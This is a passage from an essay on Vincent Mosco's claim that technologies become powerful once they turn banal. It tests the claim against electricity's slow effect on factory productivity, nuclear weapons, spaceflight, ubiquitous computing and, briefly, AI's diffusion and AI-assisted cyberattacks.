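Nye (2022) extended his earlier theory in *Seven sublimes*. A summary from NIAS, the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study, includes "intangible" and "digital" sublimes among the seven, and distinguishes between looking at images made from Hubble telescope data and living through an earthquake.

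So a digital sublime is possible, but there is less evidence that many people have felt it. Fernandez and Matt interviewed dozens of Americans between 2014 and 2018 and, according to their Sojourners article, few were awestruck by digital networks. A retired librarian had felt awe more than once when something new came out, "but it fades pretty quickly". By then the web had been in ordinary homes for about twenty years, so the interviews don't show whether the others had lost their awe or never felt any. Fernandez and Matt would like people to feel more awe, and argue that systems too large for anyone to master, including surveillance networks and artificial intelligence, ought to make people humble.

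*The Digital Sublime* draws mainly on what writers and executives wrote, so it makes a stronger case for a digital sublime in Leo Marx's sense, a way of talking, than in Nye's, a feeling. Evidence of how people talked is enough for Mosco's criticism of policy, because Gingrich didn't have to feel awe at the Internet to deregulate it. But relying on that evidence weakens the comparison with the telephone. Fischer's older interviewees had felt something that the younger ones hadn't, whereas talk about cyberspace could die down only because the speakers had found a new subject.

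A technology can also be sublime and banal at the same time. An essay on video games in Tate's *The Art of the Sublime* describes the contemporary technological sublime as a combination of elevated emotion and banality. Mosco describes computer communication as "at once" the banal infrastructure of globalization and a spectacular vision of universal intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that technologies pass from the sublime to the banal.

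Even if the digital sublime is mostly talk, it differs from hype. Hype exaggerates what a product will do or how fast a market will grow, and people can believe it calmly. WorldCom's claim about the growth of Internet traffic was hype, and the company's investors could eventually compare it with the real figures. The rhetoric of the sublime promises an escape from history or from the body, and financial accounts can't disprove that promise.

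Morgan Ames's idea of charisma is closer to Mosco's. *The Charisma Machine* (2019) studies One Laptop per Child, the project Negroponte launched in 2005 to give cheap laptops to children in poor countries. Ames adapts the term from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for leaders whose followers believe they have exceptional powers. People stay committed to a charismatic technology because of what it promises, even when it does something else. In Paraguay she found that many of the laptops were broken or unused, and that children who used them mostly wanted games, music and videos.

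The little green laptop could appeal to people without making them feel small or frightened. According to Ames, it appealed to its designers partly because it reminded them of their own childhoods with computers, while the sublime is supposed to take people beyond what they know. Charisma may explain better than the sublime why investors kept buying dot-com shares after the crash had begun, because it accounts for loyalty after a disappointment without requiring awe.

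### Bombs and rockets

Nuclear weapons are a hard case for the claim that awe always fades. An official report on the first test, in New Mexico in July 1945, described its effects as "unprecedented, magnificent, beautiful, stupendous and terrifying". Omodeo and Parkhowell, in *Towards Another Sublime, Away from the Aesthetics of Destruction*, suggest that the bomb may be the supreme example of the technological sublime, but note that Nye denied it was sublime at all. Kant's requirement that the observer be safe helps to explain how both views can be reasonable, since the scientists in New Mexico watched from a shelter, while people who fear a nuclear war have no safe place to view it from.

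In the 1950s, Las Vegas hotels advertised rooms and rooftops with a view of the nuclear tests in Nevada, and visitors took home photographs of the mushroom clouds. Omodeo and Parkhowell argue that the bomb became a familiar if uncomfortable presence, which people forget much as they forget that they will die. This supports Mosco's claim that the spectacle fades, although hardly anyone has ever used the bomb.

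Fear of the bomb has not faded as readily. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses its Doomsday Clock to show how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe, and it set the clock at two minutes to midnight in 1953 and again in 2018. The clock reflects the alarm of experts rather than the public, but the experts had lived with the bomb for longer than anyone and were no calmer in 2018 than in 1953.

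Awe at spaceflight faded much faster. Hundreds of millions of people watched the first moon landing in July 1969. The following April, American television networks declined to carry a live broadcast from Apollo 13, which was meant to make the third landing. Interest returned when an oxygen tank exploded and the crew seemed likely to die. Burke's theory fits both reactions, since the awe had faded with the novelty and the danger revived it.

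Mosco's theory fits moon rockets less well, because viewers grew bored with them long before spaceflight had any place in daily life, and rockets never became something people used without noticing, as electricity did. The people who grew bored were also mostly watching at home. Large launches still draw crowds, and the silence before the roar is as new to first-time spectators as it was in 1969.

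## Does a technology gain power only when it becomes banal?

On page 6 of *The Digital Sublime*, Mosco writes that technologies become "important forces for social and economic change" when they turn banal. But moon rockets did not change anyone's daily life after viewers grew bored with them. A technology evidently needs to do more than stop astonishing people to become important.

Mosco makes his case mostly through examples, so this is a reconstruction of the reasoning behind that sentence. A technology can change a whole society only when large numbers of people use it routinely, and routine use removes awe. By the time the large effects arrive, the awe has gone, and people's attention is in the wrong place because of the visions they formed while awestruck.

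Mosco also makes the claim in a stronger and a weaker form. The sentence on page 6 implies that a technology is not an important force until it becomes banal. In the 2002 paper, he says only that electricity drew its "greatest material strength" from becoming routine, so it could have had considerable strength earlier. One clear case of early influence would refute the stronger version but not the weaker one. Neither version settles whether banality makes a technology powerful or widespread use makes it both powerful and banal.

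### What "banal" can mean

A banal technology may be one that no longer astonishes people, or one that most people have adopted. It may also be infrastructure that nobody notices, like the wiring behind a wall, or a technology that people have stopped arguing about because they regard its ownership and rules as settled.

If "banal" means widely adopted, the thesis is nearly trivial. The telephone could hardly change how a country did business while only a few hundred people had one. This version doesn't depend on a theory of the sublime, but it is still a useful reminder about timing, because people tend to date a technology's importance from its invention.

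Under the other meanings, the thesis could be false. Cars reshaped cities while people still admired them and complained about them, so a technology can be powerful without going unnoticed. It can also be powerful while people are still arguing about it. American politicians fought throughout the 1920s and early 1930s over who should own power stations, and in 1935 Congress passed a law to break up the largest utility holding companies. By then electricity already powered most of the country's factories.

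The last meaning still has some merit, and Barthes would have agreed. A company has more power over its customers when they take its rules for facts of nature. But this is the owner's power over users, and it can grow while the technology's effect on society stays much the same.

### Electricity in the street and in the factory

Mosco models his whole argument on electricity. He quotes Nye's account of how quickly the public lost interest in electric light. In 1880 one arc light in a shop window drew a crowd, and in 1885 a lit mansion still impressed people. Electric signs followed in the 1890s, and each novelty became "hardly worth a glance". Mosco concludes that electricity was at its strongest after it "literally withdrew into the woodwork".

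Awe at electricity faded at different times in different places. At the turn of the century, a magazine still described searchlights at night as the "wands of colossal magicians". In the 1940s a Tennessee farmer told his church that the greatest thing on earth was the love of God in your heart, and that the next greatest was electricity in your home. Mosco takes this as a sign that electricity still seemed magical in places it had yet to reach, though the farmer may have been thinking of the work an electric pump would save him. Either way, electricity was still a marvel in rural Tennessee about twenty years after it had become routine in American factories.

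The economic historian Paul David supplied the figures that Mosco's argument needs. In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), he asked why computers had done so little for measured productivity and looked for an answer in the history of the dynamo, an electric generator. He updated the comparison in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). Edison introduced central power stations for lighting in 1881, but David reports that electric motors still made up less than half of one percent of the mechanical power capacity of American manufacturing at the end of that decade. The electric share was roughly 5 percent in 1899 and 11 percent in 1904. It passed half only around 1920, and Devine (1983) puts it at about 78 percent in 1929.

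The gain in productivity came late too. For about three decades, the ratio of manufacturing output to capital and labour had grown by less than one percent a year. David and Wright (1999) show in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that it grew by more than five percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, which suggests a common cause rather than a series of separate inventions.

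Much of the gain came from rearranging the factory. In a steam-powered works, one engine turned a system of shafts, which drove the machines through belts. When owners first bought electric motors, they mostly kept the shafts and used each motor to drive a group of machines. This "group drive" let them keep the old building and layout. The larger savings came with "unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, firms could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. They could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

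Owners had steam and water-powered plants that still worked, and it did not pay to replace them. Electricity became much cheaper in real terms only after about 1914 to 1917, as large regional utilities took over from generators in individual factories. These reasons for the delay had little to do with awe. Even for the 1920s, David and Wright give electricity only part of the credit. War and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices in general, than ten years before. Employers hired more carefully, and workers changed jobs less often.

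These dates support Mosco's view that the large effects come long after the excitement, but they count against banality as the cause. Passers-by stopped looking at shop lights about thirty years before factories gained much from electric motors, which is a very long delay if the loss of wonder caused the gain. Widespread use of electricity, in buildings designed for it, is enough to explain the gain, and it also helps to explain why people became bored with electricity.

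Electricity fits the last step of the argument better. The crowds of 1880 admired lamps, but much of the later industrial gain came from motors and floor plans. David, however, describes the usual mistake of enthusiasts differently. He calls it "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness that comes with age, because they see a bright distant future clearly but see the obstacles just ahead only dimly. On this view, they are often right about what a technology will eventually do but underestimate how hard it will be to get there. Promoters who said that the telephone or videotex would let people shop from home were enthusiasts of this kind, whereas people who expected the telegraph to end war were wrong about the outcome itself. Ignoring every promise made during the years of awe would therefore mean discarding some good forecasts along with the bad ones. David also warns of the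 opposite error, in which disappointed observers dismiss a slow technology as a delusion.

### Disappearing computers and ordinary horses

The history of electricity doesn't explain why going unnoticed should add to a technology's power, but the computer scientist Mark Weiser offered a reason. He thought that people can direct their attention to new goals only when they no longer have to think about their tools. "The most profound technologies are those that disappear", he wrote in *The Computer for the 21st Century*, a 1991 article about his work at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. A practised reader, for example, takes in a street sign without being aware of reading it. Weiser also used the example of electric motors, which replaced the factory's single engine with one motor for each tool, and then with many motors inside one machine. The manual for a typical car of his day listed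 22 motors, and he saw no point in drivers trying to notice them.

Weiser wanted the same for computers. His laboratory built "tabs" the size of a sticky note, "pads" the size of a page and "boards" the size of a blackboard, and he imagined hundreds of such machines in a single room. Staff wore badges that opened doors for them and let receptionists know where they were. Here inattention could well add to the kind of power that interests a political economist, because an employer who tracks people by their badges will learn more once they forget they are wearing them.

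Still, the disappearance Weiser describes comes from skill, and it is compatible with awe. Someone who no longer notices the letters on a page can be overwhelmed by the poem. Disappearing also doesn't make a technology profound. Hardly anyone notices the motor that winds a car window up and down, and it has changed very little. Weiser chose writing and electric power because they had mattered, so they can't show that disappearing made them matter.

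The historian David Edgerton assesses the importance of technologies without considering how people feel about them. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), he argues that historians pay too much attention to inventions and too little to the things people use at a given time, many of them old. The German army that invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 is remembered for its tanks, but it took more than half a million horses with it. Edgerton also argues that heavy use does not prove importance. A technology's contribution depends on what people would have done without it, and sometimes they had an alternative that was nearly as good.

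Edgerton supports Mosco's preference for the ordinary over the spectacular, but not his claim that technologies gain power after their sublime phase ends. The army's horses were important in 1941 without having gone through such a phase a few years earlier. Mosco should also have asked Edgerton's question about alternatives, since a technology can be banal and ubiquitous and still make little difference.

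### Power before banality

Mosco himself provides some of the best evidence against the stronger version of the thesis. By his account, the myth of cyberspace moved money and changed the law while people were still in awe of the technology, so cyberspace was an important force before it became banal.

Mosco can answer that this was the power of the myth and not of the device. The distinction is a good one, and an example from his own paper shows that a myth can have power before the device exists. When Ronald Reagan called for a defence against ballistic missiles, he told Mikhail Gorbachev that he saw the "hand of providence" in it. Nobody had built such a shield, yet the promise alone affected arms control. At Reykjavik in 1986, the two leaders came close to agreeing on deep cuts in nuclear weapons but failed, largely because Reagan would not confine the project to the laboratory. The banality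 thesis is more plausible if it covers only what devices do when people use them, though Mosco never quite restricts it in that way.

Investment manias make it harder to separate a technology's mythical period from its banal one. IFTF's reviewer compares Mosco with the economist Brian Arthur, who argues that railways and the telegraph began to matter after their booms. But the booms helped to pay for them. British investors lost heavily in the railway mania of the 1840s, and passengers travelled for generations on the lines they had financed. Excess cable laid during the dot-com years later carried some of the traffic that its builders had expected too soon. In such cases, people invest because of the myth, and their money builds the network that becomes powerful once it is banal. A critic who treats the mythical period as a distraction from the real history leaves out how the network came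 to be built.

Nuclear weapons are a more direct counterexample. The United States destroyed Hiroshima three weeks after the first test, and the bomb began to shape relations between the great powers almost immediately, although it was never used routinely and has not been used in war since August 1945. One could reply that Mosco meant slower changes in work and daily life, but nuclear power, which supporters once promised would be "too cheap to meter", did become routine. It supplies roughly a tenth of the world's electricity and has arguably mattered less than the weapons.

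The weapons are a counterexample to the argument's second step, because wide effects require routine use only when people must adopt a technology to feel its effects. Electricity needed millions of users because each factory or household had to install it to benefit, but one user can set off a bomb, and the people it affects do not have to adopt anything.

Another difficulty is that Mosco's examples are all technologies that succeeded. The 2002 paper draws on the telegraph, electricity, the telephone, radio and television, and mentions film as another possibility. The fact that these important technologies became familiar doesn't show that familiarity made them important.

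Videotex, the subject of Mosco's first book on the promises of new media, did well in France, but American companies gave up on it during the 1980s. Its promises lost their appeal, but it never became very influential. David's account allows for such cases, and he uses the term "blind alleys" for technologies that absorb money and effort before people abandon them. Other failures would have supported Mosco's argument. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, and people still stopped to look up at it in its last year. It never became banal or mattered much to how most people travelled.

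### Mosco's forecast for computers

In the pages that IFTF's reviewer quotes, Mosco suggests that computers built into ordinary things may prove "a more potent force for social change" than virtual worlds. He took the idea from Weiser, who considered virtual reality the opposite of his own approach because it puts a world inside the computer and leaves out desks, weather and chance encounters. Weiser called his approach "embodied virtuality", while Mosco calls it "embodied physicality".

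More than twenty years later, the forecast looks half right. Computers in cars, bank cards and warehouses have changed far more lives than headsets have, despite the tens of billions of dollars that Meta, the owner of Facebook, has spent on virtual reality. But the smartphone changed daily life most obviously, and it did not recede into the background. Weiser had complained that even a powerful notebook computer with a worldwide connection "still focuses attention on a single box", and smartphones now do the same for billions of people throughout the day.

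Mosco could have foreseen from his own political economy that companies selling their audiences to advertisers have good reason to keep people looking at the screen and little reason to let them stop noticing it.

The timing of productivity growth also fits the thesis poorly. David noted in 2000 that American productivity growth had quickened since 1997. It stayed fairly fast until about 2004 and then slowed. So the measured gain from computers came largely during the years of the digital sublime and weakened around the time that, in Wegenstein's reading, Mosco declared the computer banal. A defender could say that office computers were already dull in 1997 and that only the Internet was sublime. That may be right, but the thesis then depends on what counts as a single technology. The figures also miss a good deal. For example, David notes that airlines' round-the-clock telephone booking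 improved service for customers but did not appear in the output statistics.

Mosco estimated that it would be fifty years before anyone could know. IFTF's reviewer countered by citing the writer Adam Greenfield, who thought such systems were already appearing in some cities. The reviewer was closer on the date. The complaint that Mosco dropped the subject is more damaging, because by his own thesis it was the most important one in the book. Wegenstein also found the discussion too brief, though she was concerned with the body's part in digital experience. Mosco did return to the question in *To the Cloud* (2014), which covers data centres, among the least visible parts of computing, and the companies that run them.

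### Artificial intelligence

Mosco concludes that awestruck visions direct attention to the wrong place, and a similar argument appears in the debate about AI. "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI's effects will, in Aalborg University's summary, "unfold gradually over decades". Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* distinguish between inventing methods, building products, and diffusion, in which people try the products and then adapt to them. Someone who watches only the newest models will therefore expect the effects too soon.

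Programming fits Mosco's claim that technologies matter most once they become banal. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers and found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. People still had to review the code, which held up releases.

Slow diffusion is a good argument about offices, which must reorganise before they benefit from AI, but it is much less reassuring about attacks, because attackers have had less to reorganise and their victims need not have adopted AI at all. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reported that by late November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen AI-assisted attacks increase sharply since September. The agency said that none of the weaknesses involved were "new or novel", so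 anyone watching only for exotic methods would have missed them. But the rise took only months, while AI was still astonishing people, and a week later the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).
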